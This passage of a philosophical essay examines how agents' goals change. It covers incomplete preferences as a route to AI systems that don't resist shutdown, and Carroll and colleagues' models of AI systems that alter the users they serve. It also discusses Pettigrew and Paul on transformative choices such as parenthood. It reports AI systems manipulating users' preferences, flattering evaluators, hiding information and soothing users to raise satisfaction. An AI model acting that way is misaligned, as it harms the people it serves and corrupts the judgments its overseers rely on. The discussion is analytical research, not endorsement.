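The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the problem comes from the veto, not the incomplete preferences. He had proposed designing AI systems with such preferences so that they would not resist shutdown, and the contracts threatened this plan. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he had argued that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks choosing a plan that is worse by its own preferences.

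Suppose an agent cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. It prefers one career to another only if the first scores higher at both ends of a range of weights.

| Career | Love | Money | Score with 0.4 on love | Score with 0.6 on love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better-paid accountant | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

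Suppose an agent prefers the better-paid of two accountancy jobs but can't rank either against working as a musician. It has the worse-paid job and gets an offer of a post as a musician, which it could later exchange for the better-paid accountancy job. If it moves only to options it prefers, it stays where it is and misses the pay rise.

Thornley's Caprice Rule avoids this. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence scores at least as high on every one of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It may choose freely among the rest. It therefore accepts the musician's post and then either keeps it or takes the better-paid job. It can't end up in its old job, and it still doesn't rank music against accountancy.

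Wentworth objected that a real agent rarely knows which offers are coming. Thornley extended the rule to cover chances. Suppose accepting the musician's post leads overall to a 10 per cent chance of the better-paid accountancy job and a 90 per cent chance of staying in music. The expected scores are 4.26 and 5.84, against 6 and 4 for staying an accountant. Because one score is lower and the other higher, the gamble is also unranked against staying an accountant, so the agent may refuse it without choosing a less preferred option.

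One commenter found this unsatisfying and suggested that the agent should have to accept the post. Accepting it, and taking the better job if it comes up, never leads to anything worse than the present job in the agent's own ranking, and sometimes leads to something better. Thornley answers that a general rule of this kind would make preferences circular. In his example, A is accountancy, B is music, plus and minus signs mark slightly better and worse versions, and a coin toss decides each gamble. Under the rule, the agent prefers B to a gamble between B− and A+, that gamble to A, A to a gamble between A− and B+, and that gamble to B.

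Rationality still requires such an agent to prefer some gambles to others. Suppose a coin decides which of two boxes holds the accountancy job and which holds the musician's post, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent can't rank the left box's contents against the right's. But the left box offers the same chance of each job as the right box, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must therefore prefer the left box. Their principle doesn't settle Thornley's case, since a 90 per cent chance of music is not the same chance of something better than accountancy.

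Sami Petersen proved formal versions of the defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposes a rule for choosing without them. Petersen's agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

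The agent might still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as easily have gone to the water. For an agent that discovers its options as it goes, Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps in its preferences its past choices can close. If no new options appear, those choices close none. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule only "frontloads" the process, because the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan.

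Petersen and Thornley have the stronger argument about exploitation. An agent that plans ahead can leave options unranked without losing anything it could foresee. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts are still a good reason to expect change in a committee whose members actually hold vetoes and can bargain.

An agent usually protects a preference because losing it would lead to choices that look bad now, but Thornley also concedes that it has no such reason to protect a gap. If it came to prefer music to accountancy, it would choose music, which it doesn't rank below accountancy today. So the argument for goal preservation leaves an agent free to acquire new preferences wherever it now has none. If the birdwatcher had never ranked the marsh against her list, her summer there could have filled a gap without overturning an existing preference.

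### Could one subagent take over?

A critic of Ngo's proposal doubts that a coalition would last. The subagents could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything, which would make the agent an ordinary utility maximiser. He points to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that work together so well that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. He adds that a basic chess program plays well with one fixed way of scoring positions and no subagents.

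Ngo replies that picking a leader at random is very inefficient. He grants that coalitions can collapse, as when countries become dictatorships, but thinks such countries tend to lose out to those that don't. He also expects coalitions and agents like AIXI to behave alike at the limit of perfect planning, but thinks coalitions are the better model for anything short of it.

Whether a random leader is inefficient depends on the members' utility functions. If Alice and Bob's utilities are linear in their shares of a cake, a fair toss for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of 0.5, the same as half the cake. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, the toss still gives 0.5, but half the cake gives about 0.71. So Ngo is right when a compromise gives the members more expected utility than a random leader does.

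But the members could instead appoint a leader that maximises the equally weighted sum of their utilities. With square-root utilities, that leader would also cut the cake in half. More generally, if members can toss coins, every efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum. The case for a lasting coalition must therefore rest on Ngo's other points, that members may lie about their utilities, break their agreements or meet problems that nobody foresaw when they set the weights.

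A leader would also end gradual revision. Once a single utility function controls the birdwatcher's choices, she has Omohundro's reason to protect it. If that function came only from her list, she would stay away from the marsh. If it was a sum that gave the marsh some weight, she might go, but she would try to keep the summer from changing the weights.

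## By which goals should a change of goals be judged?

The birdwatcher's summer on the marsh is a loss if she judges it by her original goal of adding to her list, but the best thing she ever did if she judges it by the concern for the marsh that she developed later. She could commit in advance to one of these verdicts, as a resolute chooser would, but that already assumes that the goals she has when she commits are the right ones to judge by.

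Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Even before this second request, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling content, which would horrify the Alice who gave the first instruction.

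### When the reward function is part of what changes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent's action and the current state of the world determine how likely each next state is, and a single reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person whom the agent serves. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
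- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions available to the agent.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives to a step when she is in cognitive state θ.

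Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if some policy could put the person in the corresponding cognitive state. If one policy is optimal for all reachable reward functions, the agent can follow it without deciding which one to judge by.

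The main example is Bob, who starts with a low opinion of conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the content. Converted Bob scores the same two actions −100 and 100, respectively. The totals over five steps are as follows.

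| Policy | Each step scored by Bob as he then is | All steps scored by natural Bob | All steps scored by converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 50 | 50 | −500 |
| Always show the content | 300 | −500 | 500 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best, so the process is normatively ambiguous. If the system scores each step by Bob's current preferences, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so converting him beats leaving him alone once the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for any irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change would be higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that scores by current preferences will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Recommender systems that learn to collect clicks over a long period work roughly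 like this, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out natural. If he starts out converted, the system keeps showing him the content. If he then loses interest by chance, the system converts him again, against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob for his preferences may not help, because a converted Bob will ask to stay as he is.

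Judging by initial preferences can even favour changing the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he finds he hates. It keeps encouraging him, although he now loses 10 at every step by his new preferences.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each fails in at least one of their examples.

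| Objective | Whose preferences count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps a converted Bob converted, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
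| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Serves clickbait, which pleases users now and disillusions them later |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designer picks | The designer has to know which one to pick |
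| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable cognitive state | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a change of goals by final reward resembles training language models on people's comparisons of finished answers. A model can score well by flattering the people who judge it or hiding information from them, because either one changes how they evaluate its answers.

A system with myopic reward does not convert natural Bob, because its reward excludes the gains that would follow. But its reward also excludes the later harm that clickbait does to users' trust. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. So no planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

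ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most careful of the eight. It considers only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function, and picks one that can't be improved under any of those functions without scoring worse under another. Unlike the other seven, it can't leave a person worse off, by any of her own possible standards, than if nobody had built the system. But natural Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the system has to do nothing. Converted Bob rates that policy −500, but his rating can't change the result because the rule takes inaction as its baseline. It is also unclear what inaction means for a recommender system, which has to show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

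A cleverer ninth objective wouldn't solve the problem either. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example exactly the same structure and numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the structure and numbers can do both. The robot in the corridor had a similar problem, since it couldn't tell from its model and utility function why its designer had chosen a particular cell.

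One could reply that the two cases differ in ways the model leaves out, such as Diana's health or the truth of what Bob reads. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete in this way, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. Their system would need a general account of what makes one influence acceptable and another not, and nobody has written one.

### Why it doesn't help to put preferences in the state

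A defender of fixed utility functions could count Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and give the system one unchanging function that scores every combination of his cognitive state and the rest of the world.

Carroll and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide what values the new function assigns. When the system shows natural Bob conspiracy content, the combined state includes both the Bob who sees it and the Bob he becomes, and the two disagree about that step. If the function uses the first Bob's preferences, it is the same as the real-time objective, and a system maximizing it converts him. If it uses some other rule, someone has to choose that rule, and how to choose it was the original question.

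They also prove that once someone has chosen a rule U for scoring complete histories, a fixed function can always represent it. If each state includes the whole history so far, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is U of the history, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policies. The proof works equally well whether U rewards converting Bob or protecting him, so, as with the re-description problem, the existence of a fixed function is no evidence that it is the right one.

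The real-time objective adds the two Bobs' scores, which makes sense only if they use the same scale, and neither has a reason to accept the other's. Changing the numbers in the example doesn't fix this. If natural Bob gives conversion −1,000 because he finds it so terrible, that would outweigh several steps of converted Bob's approval. But converted Bob could then raise his own score to 1,000, natural Bob could answer with −10,000, and so on without end.

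### Should someone become a parent?

An AI system can at least take the cautious option of leaving Bob alone. A person deciding about her own life often has no cautious option, because staying as she is may also waste a good part of it. Pettigrew (2018) writes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, and parents have less of it. But he has watched some friends become parents and start to prefer time with their children. If the same happened to him, parenthood would suit his new values better than his current ones.

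Derek Parfit asked whether values that a person has left behind still give him reasons to act. As a young man, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and wondered whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The same question arises for a woman who wanted a child throughout her twenties and no longer does. If past desires count for as much as present ones, ten years of wanting a child might outweigh a year of not wanting one. The philosopher Richard Brandt found it strange that anyone would decide what to do partly by what he wanted ten years ago.

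Pettigrew defends a weaker claim, that a person may give her past values some weight. He compares past selves to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter and has since died. The granddaughter isn't sure whether to go to university, and nobody would think it unreasonable if she let her grandmother's wishes decide the matter. The woman in our example may likewise have saved for years and turned down jobs with long hours for the sake of a child, and she now enjoys the savings.

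One could object that the grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas the woman gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that no past self gave anything up, since each ceased to exist with its values intact. This reply works only if we treat a person as a series of selves. It is less convincing if the woman stopped wanting a child because she discovered that she dislikes looking after children, since her earlier desire then rested on a mistake.

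Some apparent changes of values are not real changes. Pettigrew thinks a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed may still have his old values and be tempted to act against them. That would explain why he feels pulled in two directions. But suppose someone converts in good health, after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and later sends for a priest when she is dying after a car accident. Her values have changed, and she is acting on the new ones. A man who wants a child for an hour after holding a friend's baby is probably more like the atheist.

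### Values that nobody can know in advance

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience is about the values a person has yet to acquire. She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values. She argues that some experiences, including having a child, are so new to a person that she can't know in advance what they are like. If so, our prospective parent can't say what utility parenthood would have for her, so she can't do the usual calculation. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

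The standard reply is to treat the unknown utility like any other unknown. If evidence from people like the chooser suggests a 60 per cent chance that she would value being a parent at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at 0, the expected value is 6. Paul objects that a choice made this way isn't authentic, because it replaces the chooser's own point of view with other people's experience. Sarah Moss objects that sparse statistics don't give anyone knowledge to act on. Pettigrew agrees with Moss about sparse statistics, but thinks that better evidence can justify a probability even if it falls short of knowledge.

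Pettigrew's reply deals with the woman's ignorance, but the 6 is an estimate of how she would value parenthood after it had changed her. Even if the estimate is accurate, she still has to decide how much that later evaluation should count now. Paul's alternative doesn't settle this either. It relies on the wish to discover a new life, which is one of her present desires, and someone without that curiosity may still have good reason to adopt.

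A person's later approval doesn't settle whether a change of goals was good either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if those people would judge themselves better off for it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) reports that Paul and Sunstein later worried that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. The test doesn't distinguish Bob from a happy parent, since both would judge themselves better off.

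### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew rejects three simpler answers. The first is that a person should choose whatever best satisfies the values she will have when the outcome occurs, but this gives her present values too little weight. The second is that her wishes about what to value should decide everything, but this lets those wishes override all her other values. The third is that everyone should use one objectively correct set of values, which he finds implausibly strong.

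He instead treats a person as something like a company. Her past, present and future selves are its members, and whichever self exists now is the chief executive and decides for all of them. She should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × (αₛ₁Uₛ₁(a) + αₛ₂Uₛ₂(a) + … + αₛₙUₛₙ(a))

- s is a way that the world and her own values might turn out over her life.
- P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s, supposing that she chooses a.
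- Uₛᵢ(a) is the utility that her self at time i, in s, gives to the resulting outcome.
- αₛᵢ is the weight of that self. Within each s, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The judgment combines the utilities of a person's several selves with the beliefs of her present self. It doesn't need the other selves' beliefs because all of her selves want their beliefs to be true, and if she is rational, her present beliefs already take account of what she knows about her other selves.

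Pettigrew gives an example of a choice between two careers, and his numbers can also describe our prospective parent. At present, she values adopting at 3 and not adopting at 5. If she doesn't adopt, her values will stay the same. If she does, she will come to value being a parent at 10. Suppose we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. Adopting is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and not adopting is worth 5, so she should adopt if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. For example, adopting is worth 5.8 if α is 0.6, but only 4.4 if α is 0.8.

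The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them. He doesn't require equal weights, because a present self that counts for no more than any other may feel alienated from its own decisions. He recommends that people consider how closely their selves are connected, an idea he takes from Parfit. Two selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by similar values, or by sacrifices that one made and the other benefits from.

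If the weight the woman gives a later self depends on the values they share, then the more parenthood would change her values, the less weight she has reason to give the parent she would become. The rule may therefore discount most heavily the changes it was meant to handle. Her later self may also set the weights differently, and the rule for combining utilities doesn't determine whose weights are right.

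The utilities of different selves also have to be on a common scale. Halving all of the parent's utilities would leave her preferences as a parent unchanged, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero point and unit of utility open. But being a parent would then have a utility of 5 instead of 10, and adopting would rank below not adopting at every positive α. Pettigrew's solution therefore requires some way to compare utilities between selves, and he spends a chapter on how to do this.

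Grain is another difficulty, meaning how finely the person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines adopting a child called Sophie. At every time, he would value this at 2 and not adopting at 1. When he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, however, the value of adopting drops to 0. (The probabilities in his 2018 draft give him a one-in-three chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer about her, which conflicts with the beliefs he describes. With consistent probabilities, adopting is worth 2 on both descriptions.)

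The level of detail in the description does matter if he expects his later beliefs to be biased. Suppose he now thinks Sophie is equally likely to be either type and values both at 2. Once he is a parent, he will value one type at 6 and the other at −10, and wishful thinking will make him 75 per cent sure that Sophie is the type he prefers. He will then value having her at 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2, which is the figure the coarse description uses for his later self. The fine description instead applies his present probabilities to his later utilities, which gives 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. If his present and later selves get equal weight, adopting is worth 2 on the coarse description and 0 on the fine one. Pettigrew's remedy is to use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the chooser's selves will care about, which here means the fine one.

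### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often argue for parenthood by saying that nearly all parents are glad they had their children. Pettigrew thinks this reasoning is always a mistake. The argument compares the utility that the parent would assign to being a parent with the utility that the same parent would assign to being childless. The weighted sum instead compares the parent's utility for being a parent with the utility that the childless self would assign to a childless life.

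He illustrates the difference with two set menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and is then served the sorbet. On the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and is then served the ice cream. After either pill, she would prefer the ice cream, which only the second menu serves. The first menu is still better, because she gets something she loves, even though she would love the ice cream more.

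That seems right for desserts, but the rule also favours acquiring values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose Bob uses it to decide whether to immerse himself in conspiracy theories. Natural Bob values that life at −100, converted Bob values it at 100, and carrying on as before is worth 10 to him now and later. If natural Bob has weight α and converted Bob has weight 1 − α, immersion is worth 100 − 200α, so he should go ahead whenever α is below 0.45. Equal weights narrowly favour staying as he is, but they would favour immersion if converted Bob valued it at 130. Only the choice of weights can keep Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist, and a weight that does so may also stop someone from becoming a happy parent.

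### Reasoning towards a new goal

A weighted sum takes a person's successive values as given and doesn't account for how she got from one set to the next, which we usually care about. Several philosophers think people can reason their way to new final goals. If they are right, the reasoning might help us judge the change.

Henry Richardson starts from the fact that many final goals are vague. A woman who wants "a family" can make this goal more specific by adopting a child, fostering, or spending more time with her nephews. She reasons well if the specific goal still counts as a version of the old one and fits better with her other goals. She can then justify the change by her earlier goal, because she is still pursuing it. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, similarly describes politicians and teachers who keep clarifying what they are trying to do while they do it. A politician who serves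 his constituents never has a fixed outcome he is trying to bring about, and he never finishes serving them.

The main objection is that specification accounts for only some changes of goals. Fostering is a more specific form of the wish for a family, but a birdwatcher who stops caring about her list and starts to care about a marsh hasn't made her old goal more specific. Treating both of her goals as specifications of a love of nature doesn't help much, because a goal that vague would have allowed almost anything. The method also leaves the choice open when several specifications fit equally well.

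Millgram also describes agents that find new goals through experience. An agent that acts only on its desires has nothing to guide it when those desires stop mattering, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy. An agent that relies on plans does badly in a failed state, where plans don't last a week. A feedback-driven agent notices when things are going well or badly and does more of what is going well and less of what is going badly, so it can pick up new goals when the old ones no longer apply. Our prospective parent might look after a friend's children on Saturdays and find that these have become the best days of her week, and on this view she has learned something about what matters.

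But a feedback-driven agent can become addicted, as Millgram points out. Nicotine and heroin act directly on the signal the agent is supposed to use to judge how things are going, and the agent may end up caring about nothing else. A conspiracy forum that makes Bob feel important could mislead him in a similar way. Some goals also provide no useful feedback until it is too late to turn back, since a few Saturdays are a poor sample of twenty years. Defenders of fixed utility functions will add that an agent that always seeks good feedback has had one goal all along. Millgram would resist that description, since he thinks almost nobody meets the conditions for having a utility function. He judges agents by whether they can stay on course through disruption, and argues that no single design does this in every environment.

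Agnes Callard describes aspiration as working to acquire a value one only partly grasps. A student who takes a music course to learn to appreciate music can't yet give the reason a music lover would give. She acts on a provisional version of it and expects to understand it better later. Pettigrew's example of Giang fits this well. Giang values seriousness and thinks joking with his friends wastes time, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he could come to do so by spending time with a friend who balances the two well. The model of Carroll and colleagues can't express his wish directly, because its reward functions score steps in the world, not changes from one reward function to another.

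Aspiration gives the later values some authority before the person has them, because she is already trying to see things as someone who holds them would. But she can't yet check whether they deserve that authority. A recruit to a cult may also believe that he only dimly understands something wonderful and will see it clearly in time. Aspiration also doesn't cover changes that nobody was working towards. Many parents didn't set out to care less about their friends, and the birdwatcher who went to the marsh to volunteer wasn't looking for a new purpose.

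Nora Ammann asks what makes the process of changing values legitimate, which is a separate question from whether the old or the new values are better. Roughly, she counts a change as more legitimate the more the person directs it and remains able to notice and correct it when it goes wrong. This criterion could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which the numbers couldn't do. Diana keeps control if she can switch off her trainer at any time and knows what it is doing. Bob loses control if the system picks his reading without telling him why, and the reading teaches him to distrust anyone who might correct him.

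Parenthood is also a hard case for this test. A parent can't easily reverse an adoption, and her attachment to the child soon removes any wish to. Yet few people would call that love illegitimate. One could say that she directed the change by choosing to adopt, but Bob might also have chosen his first video. The test must therefore specify how much a person has to understand and control, which may be as hard to settle as whether to judge the change by the earlier or later goals. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers had hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

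The birdwatcher's change of goals meets Ammann's standard fairly well. Nobody profited from changing her mind, she could have gone home on any day of the summer, and she could still compare the marsh with her list in September. Her later approval therefore carries more weight than converted Bob's, because she had chances to notice a mistake and he may not have. These facts don't prove that the marsh is a better thing to care about.
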